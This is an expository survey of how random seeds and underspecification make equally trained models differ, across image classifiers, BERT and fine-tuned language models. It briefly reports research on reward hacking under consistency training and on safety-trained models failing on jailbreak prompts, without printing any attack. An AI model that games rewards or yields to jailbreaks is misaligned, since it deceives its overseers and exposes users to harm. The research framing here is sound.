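A model can score above average because it is better at classifying such images in general, or because it happens to get more of the borderline images in this test set right. To tell these apart, Jordan split the test set into two halves of 5,000 images. If some runs had produced generally better models, the runs that did well on one half would have done well on the other. But the top quarter of runs on the first half were only 0.02 points better than average on the second, and the best run on the first half was no better than average on the second.

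Jordan also derived an estimate of how much true accuracy varies between runs. Let n be the number of test images and θᵢ (theta) the share of runs that fail on image i. Suppose a run's failure on one image says nothing about whether it will fail on another. The variance of the test error between runs would then be the sum of θᵢ(1 − θᵢ) over all images, divided by n². Any further variance means that some runs do better or worse on many images at once. The estimate is this excess, with a small correction:

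variance of true error ≈ n/(n − 1) × [variance of test error − (1/n²) Σ θᵢ(1 − θᵢ)].

Jordan proves that the estimate is correct on average over random draws of the test set. After 64 epochs, test error had a standard deviation of 0.149 points, compared with the 0.145 that independent failures alone would give. The excess corresponds to a standard deviation of only 0.033 points in true accuracy. After 4 epochs, test error had a standard deviation of 0.56 points, compared with 0.22 from independent failures alone, and the excess corresponds to 0.52 points in true accuracy. Stopping early therefore produces models with real differences in quality.

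The table includes similar results for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs, and for two language models. The last column gives the variance of true accuracy divided by the variance of test accuracy. This ratio is roughly the fraction of a run's lead on the test set that would remain, on average, on new inputs.

| Training procedure | Runs | Standard deviation on the test set | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy | Share of a test-set lead that remains |
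|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 4 epochs | 60,000 | 0.56 points | 0.52 points | 86% |
| CIFAR-10, 64 epochs | 60,000 | 0.15 points | 0.033 points | 5% |
| ImageNet | 1,000 | 0.12 points | 0.034 points | 8% |
| BERT-base, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 0.80 points | 0.21 points | 7% |
| BERT-large, fine-tuned | 1,000 | 2.24 points | 2.08 points | 86% |

A developer who tries many random seeds can find a model that scores above 95% on the CIFAR-10 test set, about 0.6 points better than average. Only about 0.03 points of that lead would remain on new images, because the developer chose the model by its test score.

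For the 64-epoch procedure, a test of one model is strong evidence about how models trained with other seeds would perform. Collapsed runs must also be very rare, since none of the 60,000 runs scored even 2 points below the best. The binomial bound implies, with 95% confidence, that at most about one run in 20,000 would fall that far. These figures apply to one fixed training set.

A small change in the settings can make the training procedure less stable with little effect on the spread of test scores. When Jordan doubled the learning rate, which controls the size of each adjustment to the weights, the standard deviation of test-set accuracy across runs rose only from 0.148 to 0.168 percentage points, but the estimated variance of true accuracy increased about fivefold.

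### The failure probability of a single input

Two models with the same accuracy can still fail on different inputs. To see how often this happens, we need the probability that a new training run produces a model that fails on a given input x:

θ(x) = P(f fails on x), where the probability covers the training run and x stays fixed.

Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee introduced θ(x) in 1985 for programs that separate teams write to the same specification. In the earlier table of runs and inputs, θ(x) is a column average. Its average over all inputs is the procedure risk, or the seed-averaged risk if only the seed varies.

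Two independent runs both fail on x with probability θ(x)². Averaged over inputs, the probability that both fail is

E[θ(X)²] = (E[θ(X)])² + Var(θ(X)).

The second term is zero only if every input is equally hard. Otherwise the two models fail on the same input more often than their error rates alone would suggest, even though the two runs are independent. The probability that exactly one of them fails is 2E[θ(X)(1 − θ(X))].

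The earlier arrangements with shared and scattered failures give the least and the most disagreement between models. If every model has 90% accuracy and the failures are shared, any two models get the same inputs right. If the failures are scattered, so that θ is 10% for every input, exactly one of the two models is right on 18% of inputs.

Jordan's figures for CIFAR-10 show where a real procedure lies. The standard deviation of 0.145 points from independent failures implies that θ(1 − θ) averages about 2.1% over the test images. From this and the average error rate of 5.58%, we can work out how two typical runs compare:

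| Result on a test image | Estimated from Jordan's runs | If all images were equally hard |
|---|---|---|
| Both models fail | 3.5% | 0.3% |
| Exactly one model fails | 4.2% | 10.5% |
| Both models are right | 92.3% | 89.2% |

When the model from one training run misclassifies an image, the model from another run also misclassifies it about 62% of the time. On about 420 of the 10,000 test images, one model is right and the other is wrong. Each model is right on about half of these, so their overall accuracies are nearly equal.

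A run's errors on different images are nearly independent. For example, about 36.2% of runs classified one of the images correctly, and 60.7% classified another correctly. If the two results were independent, 21.97% of runs would get both right, and 21.83% did. Chance successes and chance errors therefore cancel out over a large number of images.

A hospital could retrain a diagnostic model with a new seed and measure the same accuracy as before, but a few patients with borderline images would still get a different diagnosis. Summers and Dinneen found that even a tiny disturbance is enough to change individual predictions in this way. Jordan repeated their experiment by multiplying one starting weight by 1.001. After 128 epochs, the disturbed and undisturbed models disagreed on 5.14% of test images, compared with 5.19% for models trained with different seeds.

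Jordan explains the variation in test scores by a property that Yiding Jiang and colleagues reported in 2021. If 30% of runs label an image "cat", the chance that it really is a cat is about 30%. Suppose there are only two classes, and a share q of runs puts an image in class 1. The image belongs to class 1 with probability q, so a run gets it wrong with probability 2q(1 − q), while the variance of its failures between runs is q(1 − q), exactly half as much. When true accuracy hardly varies, this leads to a simple rule:

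variance of test error between runs ≈ error rate / 2n.

With a 5% error rate and 10,000 test images, the rule gives a standard deviation of 0.16 percentage points. Jordan tested it on 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, and it predicted the measured variation very closely. A developer who has trained only one model can therefore estimate how much the test score would change with a new seed. But the rule assumes the procedure is stable, so it cannot be used to detect an unstable one.

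### When runs fall into two groups

Fine-tuning, which continues training an existing model on a smaller, more specific data set, is often less stable. Jordan fine-tuned BERT-base and the larger BERT-large 1,000 times each on MRPC, a task in which the model decides whether two sentences mean the same thing. The true accuracy of the BERT-large models had a standard deviation of 2.08 points, about ten times the 0.21 points for BERT-base. Some of the BERT-large models were more than 15 points apart on the test set.

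Running the fine-tuning several times and keeping the best model makes sense for BERT-large, because most of a model's lead in test accuracy reflects a real difference between models. For BERT-base, this mostly selects models that scored well by chance. The top 15% of BERT-base seeds on a validation set (held-out data used to choose between models) were only 0.09 points better than average on the test set.

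A standard deviation does not show whether all runs vary a little or a few fail badly. If 99 of 100 runs scored the same and one scored 20 points lower, the standard deviation would be about 2 points. The average would be only 0.2 points below the score of the other 99.

Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, found training runs that split into two groups. They took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an open language model with half a billion weights, and reset its last attention layer and its output layer to random values. They then continued training it on mixtures of news text and questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time.

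| Share of MMLU questions in the training data | Accuracy of the 80 models |
|---|---|
| 5% | Near 0% for most |
| 10% | One group near 0%, another at 25% or above |
| More than 20% | Around 25% or above for all |

The models near 0% scored below the 25% expected from guessing among the four options because they had not learned to answer in the required format. With the 10% mixture, the average accuracy falls between the two groups, and hardly any of the models score close to it.

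All-or-nothing scoring can create an artificial gap between models that are almost the same, and some researchers explain sudden jumps in language models' abilities this way. Zhao and colleagues checked for this by measuring the loss, which changes smoothly with the probabilities the model gives to each answer. The runs still fell into two groups, and a statistical test rejected the hypothesis that the losses had a single peak (p < 0.001). The training losses of the 80 runs, however, formed a single smooth peak and so did not reveal the split.

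Model size also mattered. With the same 10% mixture, all 80 runs of a 1.5-billion-weight version scored around 25% or above. Zhao and colleagues think a run's chance of success often rises gradually with model size, even when single runs seem to show a sudden breakthrough. They trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, with 200 seeds for each size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. As the networks grew, the most common score jumped suddenly, but the share of runs with at least 20% accuracy mostly rose gradually. A researcher who trains one network of each size could see either a sudden jump or steady progress, depending on the seeds.

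In another of their tasks, networks learned to turn statements into questions from examples that fit two grammatical rules. Most of the larger networks applied the correct rule to every test sentence, but some applied the wrong rule every time. Both tests use inputs unlike the training examples, and runs often differ more on such inputs.

The MMLU evidence comes from partly reset models because training many large models from scratch would have cost too much. These runs all began with the same pretrained layers, so full training runs could differ from one another more or less than these did.

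### Repeating the pretraining of language models

Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a language model learns to predict text. *PolyPythias* (2025) repeated it for Pythia, a family of open language models, adding 45 runs to the existing ones for a total of ten seeds at each of five model sizes. The paper compared the models' scores on standard tasks, their internal representations and how their weights changed during training. It concluded that language modelling is largely stable, "with some exceptions".

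Ten runs per size are too few to show how common the exceptions are. If one run in ten is bad, the true share of bad runs could be as high as 39%, at 95% confidence. Pooling all 50 runs would narrow the range, but the result would apply only to a mixture of five sizes, each of which is a different training procedure.

Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the probabilities that different runs give to each token. They measured the gap with the Kullback–Leibler divergence and found four phases in training:

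1. An initial uniform phase.
2. A phase in which the models quickly become more alike.
3. A phase in which they quickly move apart.
4. A phase in which they slowly become more alike again.

In the last phase, predictions from different seeds became similar again faster in larger models, and never did in smaller ones. This suggests that a model needs a certain size before its predictions depend less on the seed. The models also agreed more reliably on frequent words, and on function words such as "the" and "of", than on rare words and words that carry more of the meaning. Since frequent words make up most of a text, a small average difference per token can hide larger differences on the words that matter most to a reader.

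### Counting the runs that fail

Developers often publish the settings for a fine-tuned model so that others can repeat the training on their own computers or with their own data. In *One Checkpoint, Many Runs*, Choi, Kang and Ahn (2026) argue that developers should also publish how often the training fails. They define a model recipe as everything that determines the result apart from the random draw: the base model, the training data, the procedure and its settings, the software, and the rules for what varies between runs. Applying the same procedure to different data gives a new recipe.

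The user of a recipe chooses a minimum score τ (tau), called the bar. A failure-rate claim then says that

P(a new run scores below τ) ≤ ε.

Here ε is the tolerated share of bad runs, whereas in the earlier guarantees it was a failure rate over inputs. The claim has almost the same form as a training-conditional guarantee, but it uses each model's score on one fixed evaluation set instead of its true risk.

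Choi and colleagues tested 36 recipes, made from nine language models and four amounts of training data, and ran each one 59 times. The task was HaluEval-QA, in which a model decides whether the answer to a question is made up. They scored every model on the same 500 examples by balanced accuracy, which gives both classes equal weight, and set the threshold at 0.70, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

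One recipe fine-tuned RoBERTa-large, a relative of BERT, on 2,000 examples. Its 59 runs had an average score of 0.884, well above the bar, but almost none scored close to that average. Most scored about 0.97, while 12 fell below the bar, several of them near 0.50. If a company used this recipe to train a separate detector for each customer, about one in five customers would get a detector below the bar.

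The researchers describe these runs as differing only in the seed, but the seed also determined which examples each run took from a shared pool. The spread therefore partly reflects differences in the training data. Choi and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which runs failed even with a fixed training set, so the choice of examples is unlikely to be the only cause.

To bound the share of bad runs, they use the binomial bound with training runs in place of test inputs. If k of N runs fail, the bound is the largest failure probability at which k or fewer failures would still occur at least 10% of the time. For 12 failures in 59 runs it is 28.6%, with 90% confidence. Choi and colleagues accept a recipe only if this bound is no higher than the tolerated share, which they set at 10%. The same rule leads to different decisions for these three recipes:

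| Recipe | Failed runs out of 59 | 90% upper bound on the share of bad runs | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT-base, 500 examples | 0 | 3.8% | Accept |
| DeBERTa-v3-base, 500 examples | 3 | 11.0% | Not established |
| RoBERTa-large, 2,000 examples | 12 | 28.6% | Not established |

The DeBERTa recipe failed in only 5% of its runs, but 59 runs are too few to show that its true failure rate is below 10%. More runs could determine whether it is. The developer would do better to change the RoBERTa recipe than to run it more times.

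Choi and colleagues compared this rule with other ways of judging a recipe from repeated runs. They applied each rule to 29 of a recipe's 59 runs and checked its decision against the other 30. The last column shows how often more than 10% of those 30 runs failed after a rule had accepted the recipe.

| Accept the recipe if | Recipes accepted after 5 runs | Recipes accepted after 59 runs | Acceptances with too many held-out failures |
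|---|---|---|---|
| The average is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| The median is at least 0.70 | 27 | 27 | 48% |
| The average minus two standard deviations is at least 0.70 | 16 | 11 | 4% |
| At most 10% of runs fail | 19 | 12 | 9% |
| The upper bound is at most 10% | 0 | 9 | 0.6% |

The rule based on two standard deviations does fairly well with 29 runs, but it accepts more recipes after 5 runs than after 59. Small samples often contain no failed runs, which makes the estimated standard deviation too small. The upper bound avoids this mistake because it cannot accept any recipe after fewer than 22 runs. But even after 59 runs, it has just a 43% chance of accepting a recipe that fails in only 5% of runs.

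The share of bad runs depended heavily on the details of the recipe. BERT-base never failed on the original task with 500 training examples, but it failed in 20 of 29 runs when retrained on a similar task about dialogues. Mistral-7B failed in 21% of runs under one recipe and 2% under another. The second recipe trained for longer, made smaller adjustments, used a different prompt and allowed a different set of weights to change. All the main recipes used short training runs without a gradual start, so a more careful developer might see fewer failures.

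Choi and colleagues propose a "recipe card" that lists the recipe, the bar, the tolerated share, the number of runs and failures, and the upper bound, along with who chose the bar and who accepted the risk. The developer has to set the bar and the number of runs in advance and count every run, including discarded ones. In their survey of 300 fine-tuned language models, the documentation gave results from more than one run for only three models and a failure rate for none.

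A user with labelled data can also avoid collapsed models by testing each new model and rejecting the bad ones, even without knowing the failure rate. The rate still helps in choosing a recipe and planning runs, since a recipe that fails one time in five needs 1.25 runs on average to produce a model that passes. The rate matters more when a system retrains automatically and nobody tests each model.

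### Seeds and base models in one average

A published spread can also combine results from several procedures. In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) studied methods that train a language model to give more consistent answers, mostly by fine-tuning it on its own output. They trained models to misbehave in particular ways, such as reward hacking, and then measured how consistency training changed the misbehaviour. In one method, Diverse-Decoding, the model answers each question in three ways, a second model picks one of the answers, and the first model trains on the answers picked. This reduced reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average, but increased it in roughly 20% of runs.

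The 20% figure covers 25 runs, with five seeds for each of five base models, so it doesn't mean a developer has a one-in-five chance of an unlucky seed. Reward hacking fell in 20 of the 25 runs. Africa and Mani link the 20% to the standard deviation of 28.6 points, but a bell curve with the same average and spread would put about 17% of runs above zero, so the count of runs is the better basis for the figure.

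Results for individual base models suggest that the choice of model mattered more than the seed. Diverse-Decoding reduced reward hacking by 61.3 points in Llama-3.1-8B, 44.7 points in Mistral-7B and 36.7 points in an instruction-tuned version of the Llama model. If these are averages over five seeds, reward hacking must have increased by about 2 points on average in the other two models, Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B, to give the overall figure. Differences between base models alone would then produce a standard deviation of at least 26 points, most of the reported spread. The increases were probably concentrated in Gemma-2-9B and GPT-OSS-20B.

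A developer who has already chosen a base model needs to know what share of runs from that model are bad. Five seeds would give only a rough estimate.

### Few runs of large models

The number of repeated runs falls quickly as models get larger. The last column of this table gives the highest share of bad runs that would be consistent, at 95% confidence, with a record of no bad runs:

| Training that researchers repeated | Runs of one procedure | Highest share of bad runs if all were good |
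|---|---|---|
| Small image classifier | 60,000 | 0.005% |
| Fine-tuning BERT | 1,000 | 0.3% |
| Partly reset language model, 0.5 billion weights | 80 | 3.7% |
| Fine-tuning language models of up to 15 billion weights | 59 | 5.0% |
| Pretraining BERT | 25 | 11% |
| Pretraining a Pythia model | 10 | 26% |
| Training on a model of 35 billion weights | 3 | 63% |
| Consistency training on a model of 70 billion weights | 1 | 95% |

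None of these experiments repeats the pretraining of a frontier model. A developer who has trained one such model and found it good is in the position described in the last row, if we consider only the number of runs.

Runs of smaller models can help only if the share of bad runs stays similar as models grow. In experiments by Zhao et al. and Fehlauer et al., larger models tended to be more stable. But Africa and Mani found that the direction of an effect can change with model size. Consistency training reduced reward hacking in 58% of runs on models with 7 to 20 billion weights, but increased it in all ten runs on models with 70 billion. Those ten runs used one seed for each combination of five methods and two base models, so they cannot show how much the results vary between seeds.

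## How equally accurate models come apart on unfamiliar inputs

Researchers tested most of these repeated runs on inputs much like the training data, where a standard image classifier's true accuracy hardly depends on the seed. Equal scores on those inputs don't show that the models behave alike on others. An underspecified procedure can return many models with about the same held-out performance. If the procedure selects only for that performance, the developer gets an arbitrary one of these models, which is a problem if they treat other kinds of input differently.

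Models can also fail on unfamiliar inputs because the best model for the training distribution is unsuited to the intended use, which D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure. They describe a skin lesion classifier that relied heavily on surgical ink. Doctors had marked the lesions they judged cancerous, so the ink helped predict cancer in the training data, and a model that ignored it would have scored worse. The model was meant to help doctors make that judgement, so in use there would be no ink. Retraining with a new seed would not help, because every accurate model would rely on the ink. In an underspecified procedure, some of the equally accurate models would do well in use, but the developer may not have one of them.

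### An epidemic with two unknowns

A standard model of an epidemic shows how this happens. It divides a population of N people into susceptible (S), infected (I) and recovered (R), and describes how the numbers change:

dS/dt = −β(I/N)S

dI/dt = β(I/N)S − I/D

dR/dt = I/D

Here β (beta) is the rate at which infected people transmit the disease, and D is the average number of days they stay infectious. D'Amour and colleagues simulated an epidemic with these equations and then fitted β and D to the infections recorded up to an early date. The fitted model therefore had exactly the right form, and only β and D were unknown.

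Early in an epidemic nearly everyone is susceptible, so S/N is close to 1 and the second equation becomes

dI/dt ≈ (β − 1/D) × I.

Infections grow exponentially at the rate β − 1/D. The early data fix this difference but say almost nothing about β and D separately.

Suppose infections grow by 10% a day. Each infected person then infects βD = 1 + 0.1D others at first. If we call this number R₀, the equations imply that the share of people infected at the peak is 1 − (1 + ln R₀)/R₀. Four pairs of values that fit the early data equally well give very different peaks:

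| Days infectious (D) | Transmission rate (β) | People each case infects at first | Share infected at the peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.10 | 1.1 | 0.4% |
| 2 | 0.60 | 1.2 | 1.5% |
| 10 | 0.20 | 2 | 15% |
| 20 | 0.15 | 3 | 30% |

The largest peak is about 70 times the smallest. The published example also has two equally good fits whose predicted peaks differ by orders of magnitude.

The fitting procedure starts from a guess for D and adjusts both numbers until the error stops falling, so the forecast depends on the guess. When D'Amour and colleagues drew the guess from a different distribution, the distribution of forecasts changed. The share of 1,000 runs that predict a peak above 10% would therefore mostly reflect the choice of guesses, and would not be the probability of a large epidemic. Epidemiologists settle the question with evidence from outside the case counts, such as studies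 of how long patients carry the virus.

The arbitrary choice that makes equally accurate models differ need not be random. Geneticists predict traits with linear models built on genetic variants, many of which nearly always occur together, so they usually pick one variant to represent each cluster. D'Amour and colleagues used the records of a mainly British group to build 1,000 models of pressure inside the eye, each with different representatives. All 1,000 did about equally well on other British people. On people from other backgrounds, their errors varied far more, and the rank correlation between the models' scores on the two groups was only 0.135. Models that used the usual rule for picking representatives did slightly better than those with random picks on the British data, but no better on the rest.

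### Retrain, match and stress-test

Nobody can list the equally good solutions for a neural network as we did for the epidemic. D'Amour and colleagues sampled some of them instead:

1. Train several models, changing only something that should not matter, usually the seed.
2. Confirm that the models have nearly equal held-out performance.
3. Give them stress tests, which are evaluations on inputs chosen to probe a behaviour that held-out accuracy does not measure.
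4. Check whether the spread in the stress-test scores is large, whether held-out scores fail to predict it, and whether it reflects systematic differences between the models.

Some stress tests compare a model's performance across subgroups, such as patients with different skin types. Others use data from a shifted distribution, such as photographs from a new camera. A third kind changes one detail of an input that should not affect the output and checks whether it does.

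The method can detect underspecification but cannot rule it out. A few seeds produce only some of the models the procedure could return, and developers make many other arbitrary choices, such as the batch size or learning rate schedule.

For photographs, the researchers trained an image classifier called ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times with different seeds. They also took one checkpoint of a larger classifier, BiT, which Google had pretrained on about 300 million images, and fine-tuned it on ImageNet 30 times. They tested all the models on artificially damaged copies of the ImageNet test images and on ObjectNet, a set of photographs that show familiar objects in unusual positions and settings. The table gives the average accuracy, with the standard deviation between runs in brackets:

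| Test images | ResNet-50, 50 runs | BiT, 30 runs |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 75.9% (0.1) | 86.2% (0.1) |
| Pixelated | 19.7% (2.4) | 55.5% (0.8) |
| Low contrast | 9.1% (0.8) | 46.2% (1.9) |
| Motion blur | 10.0% (0.7) | 51.5% (0.8) |
| Changed brightness | 60.7% (0.3) | 72.3% (0.2) |
| ObjectNet | 25.9% (0.2) | 52.0% (0.5) |

The ResNet-50 runs vary more than 20 times as much on pixelated images as on ordinary ones. Chance explains little of this variation. If failures on the 50,000 test images were independent, the standard deviation between runs would be at most about 0.18 points.

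Two ResNet-50 models gave different labels to 16% of ImageNet images on average, and to 51% of ObjectNet images. Part of the increase comes from the choice of objects, since the models disagreed on 24.5% of the ImageNet images that show the kinds of object in ObjectNet. Although retraining changes some mistakes, the models also shared many. They gave the same label to 49% of ObjectNet images, but both could have been right on at most 26%, so they agreed on a wrong label for at least 23%.

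### Medical models

D'Amour and colleagues fine-tuned ten models to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina, varying only the random starting weights of the fine-tuning stage. They tested the models on images from a type of camera that did not appear in training. The area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a model ranks a random diseased eye above a random healthy one, varied more between models on these images than on the standard test.

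The new camera supplied only 287 images, compared with 3,712 in the standard test, so some extra spread would arise by chance. A significance test that accounts for the sample sizes gave a p-value of 0.007. Two of the models also had similar calibration on all four familiar cameras (their predicted risks matched the true rates of disease about equally well) but clearly different calibration on the new one. A clinic that bought such a camera could not tell from the standard test how well its model would work with that camera.

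The evidence on skin conditions is weaker. Ten classifiers varied more in accuracy within some skin types than they did overall. The researchers checked how often random groups of the same size would vary as much:

| Skin type | Test images | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| II | 437 | 0.29 |
| III | 2,619 | 0.54 |
| IV | 798 | 0.03 |
| V | 109 | 0.42 |

Only the result for type IV is hard to attribute to chance. With four independent tests and no real effect, at least one p-value of 0.03 or lower would occur about 11% of the time. The researchers call these results exploratory, and the results support further testing of this system more than any firm claim about it.

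A third medical example concerns acute kidney injury, which hospitals diagnose from blood tests. Staff order some tests routinely in the morning and others when they are worried about a patient, so the timing of a test depends on both the patient's condition and the particular hospital's practices. D'Amour and colleagues trained 15 models on hospital records, using five seeds for each of three network designs, and all 15 scored about the same on held-out records. When the researchers shifted the recorded times and removed blood tests that were not directly relevant to the diagnosis, the models' scores fell and varied more. Even models that differed only in their seed changed their warnings for largely different patients and times.

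### Shortcuts in language models

A shortcut is a cue that usually predicts the right answer in the training data but isn't the reason the answer is right. In their language experiments, D'Amour and colleagues pretrained the larger version of BERT five times and fine-tuned each copy 20 times per task. Having 100 models for each task let the researchers separate the effects of pretraining from those of fine-tuning.

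One task was to score how similar two sentences are. A test for a gender shortcut compared a sentence such as "a doctor is walking" with versions about a man and a woman, then measured the correlation between the gap in similarity and the real share of women in each occupation. The models were about equally good at the task, with correlations of 0.87 to 0.90 with human scores, but their gender correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In working out whom a pronoun refers to, accuracy ranged from 96.0% to 96.5% and the gender correlation from 0.26 to 0.51. An earlier comparison of quite different kinds of system had found gender correlations of 0.31 to 0.55, a range about as wide as the one from this single procedure. Models from the same pretraining run tended to have similar gender correlations, so part of the shortcut was in place before fine-tuning began.

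McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, found an even wider spread from fine-tuning alone. They fine-tuned one pretrained checkpoint of the smaller BERT 100 times on MNLI, a data set for judging whether one sentence follows from another. They varied only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final layer. All 100 models scored between 83.6% and 84.8% on new MNLI examples, and pairs of models agreed on 93.1% of the labels on average.

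The stress test was HANS, a set of sentence pairs designed to catch models that judge by shared words. "The doctor visited the lawyer" does not imply "the lawyer visited the doctor", although the words are the same. On pairs like this one, with subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%. Other constructions in which the second sentence reuses words from the first without following from it gave these results:

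| Construction | Lowest of 100 models | Highest | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject and object swapped | 0% | 66% | 19% |
| Prepositional phrase ("the judge behind the manager") | 4% | 76% | 41% |
| Relative clause ("the banker who the tourists saw") | 9% | 67% | 33% |
| Conjunction ("the presidents and the tourists") | 12% | 72% | 45% |
| Passive ("the senators were helped by the managers") | 0% | 4% | 1% |

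The passive is the only case that every model fails. This looks like a structural failure, but the table isn't enough to establish that, because all 100 models started from the same pretrained weights and a weakness in those weights would give the same result. The other rows show underspecification, although even the best model is far from reliable. On swapped sentences, the standard deviation between runs was 17 points. If failures were independent, the spread would be that large only if the test had about five sentences.

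McCoy and colleagues suspected that repeating the pretraining would add still more variation. D'Amour and colleagues tested this with their 100 larger models, which scored between 83.4% and 84.4% on MNLI. They found that the pretraining seed affected results on HANS and about a dozen other stress tests. Held-out accuracy predicted most of these results poorly. Its rank correlation with results on HANS was 0.07. The exception was a test with added spelling mistakes, where the correlation was about 0.4.

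### Two basins

If we think of the loss as the height of a landscape, with a position for every possible set of weights, training moves downhill and ends in a low place. Two models with equal loss may lie in one valley or in separate ones. Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, examined this for the 100 models from McCoy's experiment. They moved in a straight line from the weights of model A to those of model B,

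θ(α) = αθ_A + (1 − α)θ_B,

and measured the loss on ordinary MNLI examples along the way. (Here θ stands for weights, and α runs from 0 to 1.)

The loss stayed low all along the line between two models that did well on swapped words, and also between two that did badly. It rose to a barrier between a model that did well and one that did badly. The researchers used the height of the largest barrier along the line to measure the distance between two models, then sorted the models into two clusters by that distance. They found that a model's cluster predicted its HANS accuracy well. The larger cluster was sensitive to sentence structure, while the smaller one treated a sentence more like an unordered collection of words.

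More training did not merge the clusters. In a similar experiment with pairs of questions, models near the boundary sometimes moved into the better cluster, while models near the centre of the worse cluster moved deeper into it. Juneja and colleagues conclude that researchers may be able to tell early in training which behaviour the finished model will have.

This is some evidence that ordinary data can reveal the difference if we measure more than accuracy. *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) reports that comparing the models' internal activations on MNLI sentences also separates the two groups. But both methods compare models with one another, so a developer with a single checkpoint can't use them. Even a developer with many models still needs a stress test to find out which group handles unfamiliar inputs better.

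The two clusters also differ in ordinary accuracy by a small but significant amount, which complicates the label "underspecified". With enough held-out data, a developer might therefore identify the better cluster by accuracy alone. Juneja and colleagues accept that one could describe the clusters in terms of ordinary performance instead.

### How much of the spread is real

Jordan's results on familiar images invite the suspicion that stress-test spreads are luck on the test set too. He applied the same correction to 1,000 ImageNet classifiers of a smaller design, ResNet-18, whose runs differed only in the seed:

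| Test images | Estimated standard deviation of true accuracy |
|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.034 points |
| ImageNet-V2, a new sample meant to match the original | 0.071 points |
| ObjectNet | 0.179 points |
| ImageNet-R, which includes many drawings | 0.181 points |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 0.257 points |

So the runs really do differ five to eight times as much on shifted images as on ImageNet. D'Amour and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with a cruder test. Their ResNet-50 runs varied more on ObjectNet than random errors would explain (p = 0.002), but not on ImageNet (p = 0.2).

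Jordan's figures also show that these differences can be small. With a standard deviation of 0.257 points, the best and worst of 50 runs will typically differ by just over one point in accuracy on sketches, a gap few developers would consider severe. Broad test sets like these mix many kinds of difficulty, so a run's poor results on one kind may be offset by good results on another. The very wide spreads come from narrow tests, such as swapped subjects and objects, where nearly every answer depends on the same learned tendency.

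In Jordan's data, accuracy on ImageNet explains less than 1% of the variance between runs on any of the shifted sets. This is weak evidence about whether better classifiers are also more robust, because only about 8% of the variance in ImageNet scores reflects real differences between models, and noise in the scores lowers their measured correlation with other results. A measured correlation of 0.1 could come from a true correlation of about 0.35. This makes no difference to a developer choosing between seeds, who has only the measured scores.

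Other research suggests that models with similar accuracy on familiar inputs usually have similar accuracy on shifted inputs too. Miller and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, compared many models on familiar and shifted test sets and often found that the two accuracies, suitably rescaled, lay close to a straight line. Baek and colleagues (2022), in *Agreement-on-the-Line*, found that the rate at which pairs of neural networks agree often follows the same line, which lets a developer estimate accuracy on shifted inputs without labels for them.

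These trends are compatible with underspecification because they compare models whose ordinary accuracies differ widely. For runs with the same ordinary accuracy, the line predicts the same accuracy under shift, and underspecification is the remaining scatter around the line. The figures for ResNet-50 and BiT give a rough idea of its size. BiT is 10.3 points better on ImageNet and 35.8 points better on pixelated images, or about 3.5 points for each ImageNet point. The ResNet-50 runs differ by about 0.11 points on ImageNet, so this trend would predict a spread of 0.4 points on pixelated images, but the actual spread is 2.4. For ObjectNet, the same calculation predicts 0.3 points, and the actual spread is 0.2. The trend could explain the whole ObjectNet spread if the ImageNet differences were real, but Jordan's results suggest that they are mostly luck.

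The line has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found much weaker relations for some artificial corruptions and for tissue images from different hospitals. Teney and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found cases in which models with better ordinary accuracy did worse under shift. They argue that earlier comparisons missed such cases because of how researchers had selected the models. An inverse relation is more like the surgical ink example than the epidemic one, since the extra accuracy comes from a cue that fails elsewhere. Choosing the checkpoint with the best held-out score would then reduce accuracy under shift.

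### Safety-trained language models

The experiments with BERT and ResNet date from 2019 and 2020, and even the larger BERT has only 340 million weights. Researchers still rarely compare runs of current language models with different random seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025), a study of cognitive biases in language models, attributes this to the high cost of fine-tuning large models and uses three seeds itself.

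*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) used five seeds to study how far training a model further on ordinary instructions weakens its refusal of harmful requests. Harmfulness rose in every case, but the size of the increase sometimes depended on the seed. In the most extreme case, the final harmfulness score of a Llama model with about a billion weights ranged from 0.73 to 0.82 across seeds.

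The largest test so far is *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (Chang, Kuo and colleagues, 2026). A jailbreak is a prompt that wraps a harmful request in a story, role or other disguise to get past a model's safety training. The researchers tested whether a second pretraining run on the same data would produce a model that fails on the same jailbreaks. They started with 75 existing base models of a billion weights each, trained on 25 collections of text with three pretraining seeds per collection. They then made two safety-trained versions of each base model, using the same examples in a different order, for a total of 150 models.

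Each model answered 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and a second model judged whether each answer was a refusal. This gave a failure rate for every prompt and model. The researchers then correlated these rates between pairs of models, with a correction for the noise from having only 20 answers:

| What the two models share | Correlation of failure rates across prompts |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
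| The same training text, different pretraining seeds | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Squaring these figures shows that one model's failure rates account for about 97% of the variation between prompts in the failure rates of another model from the same pretraining run, but only 66% when the other model comes from a different run on the same text. Changing the text as well makes little further difference. The order was the same for all 25 collections, and the gap between the first two rows also appeared in models with 150 million and 300 million weights. Two of the researchers found the same gap when they labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand, although with a wide margin of error.

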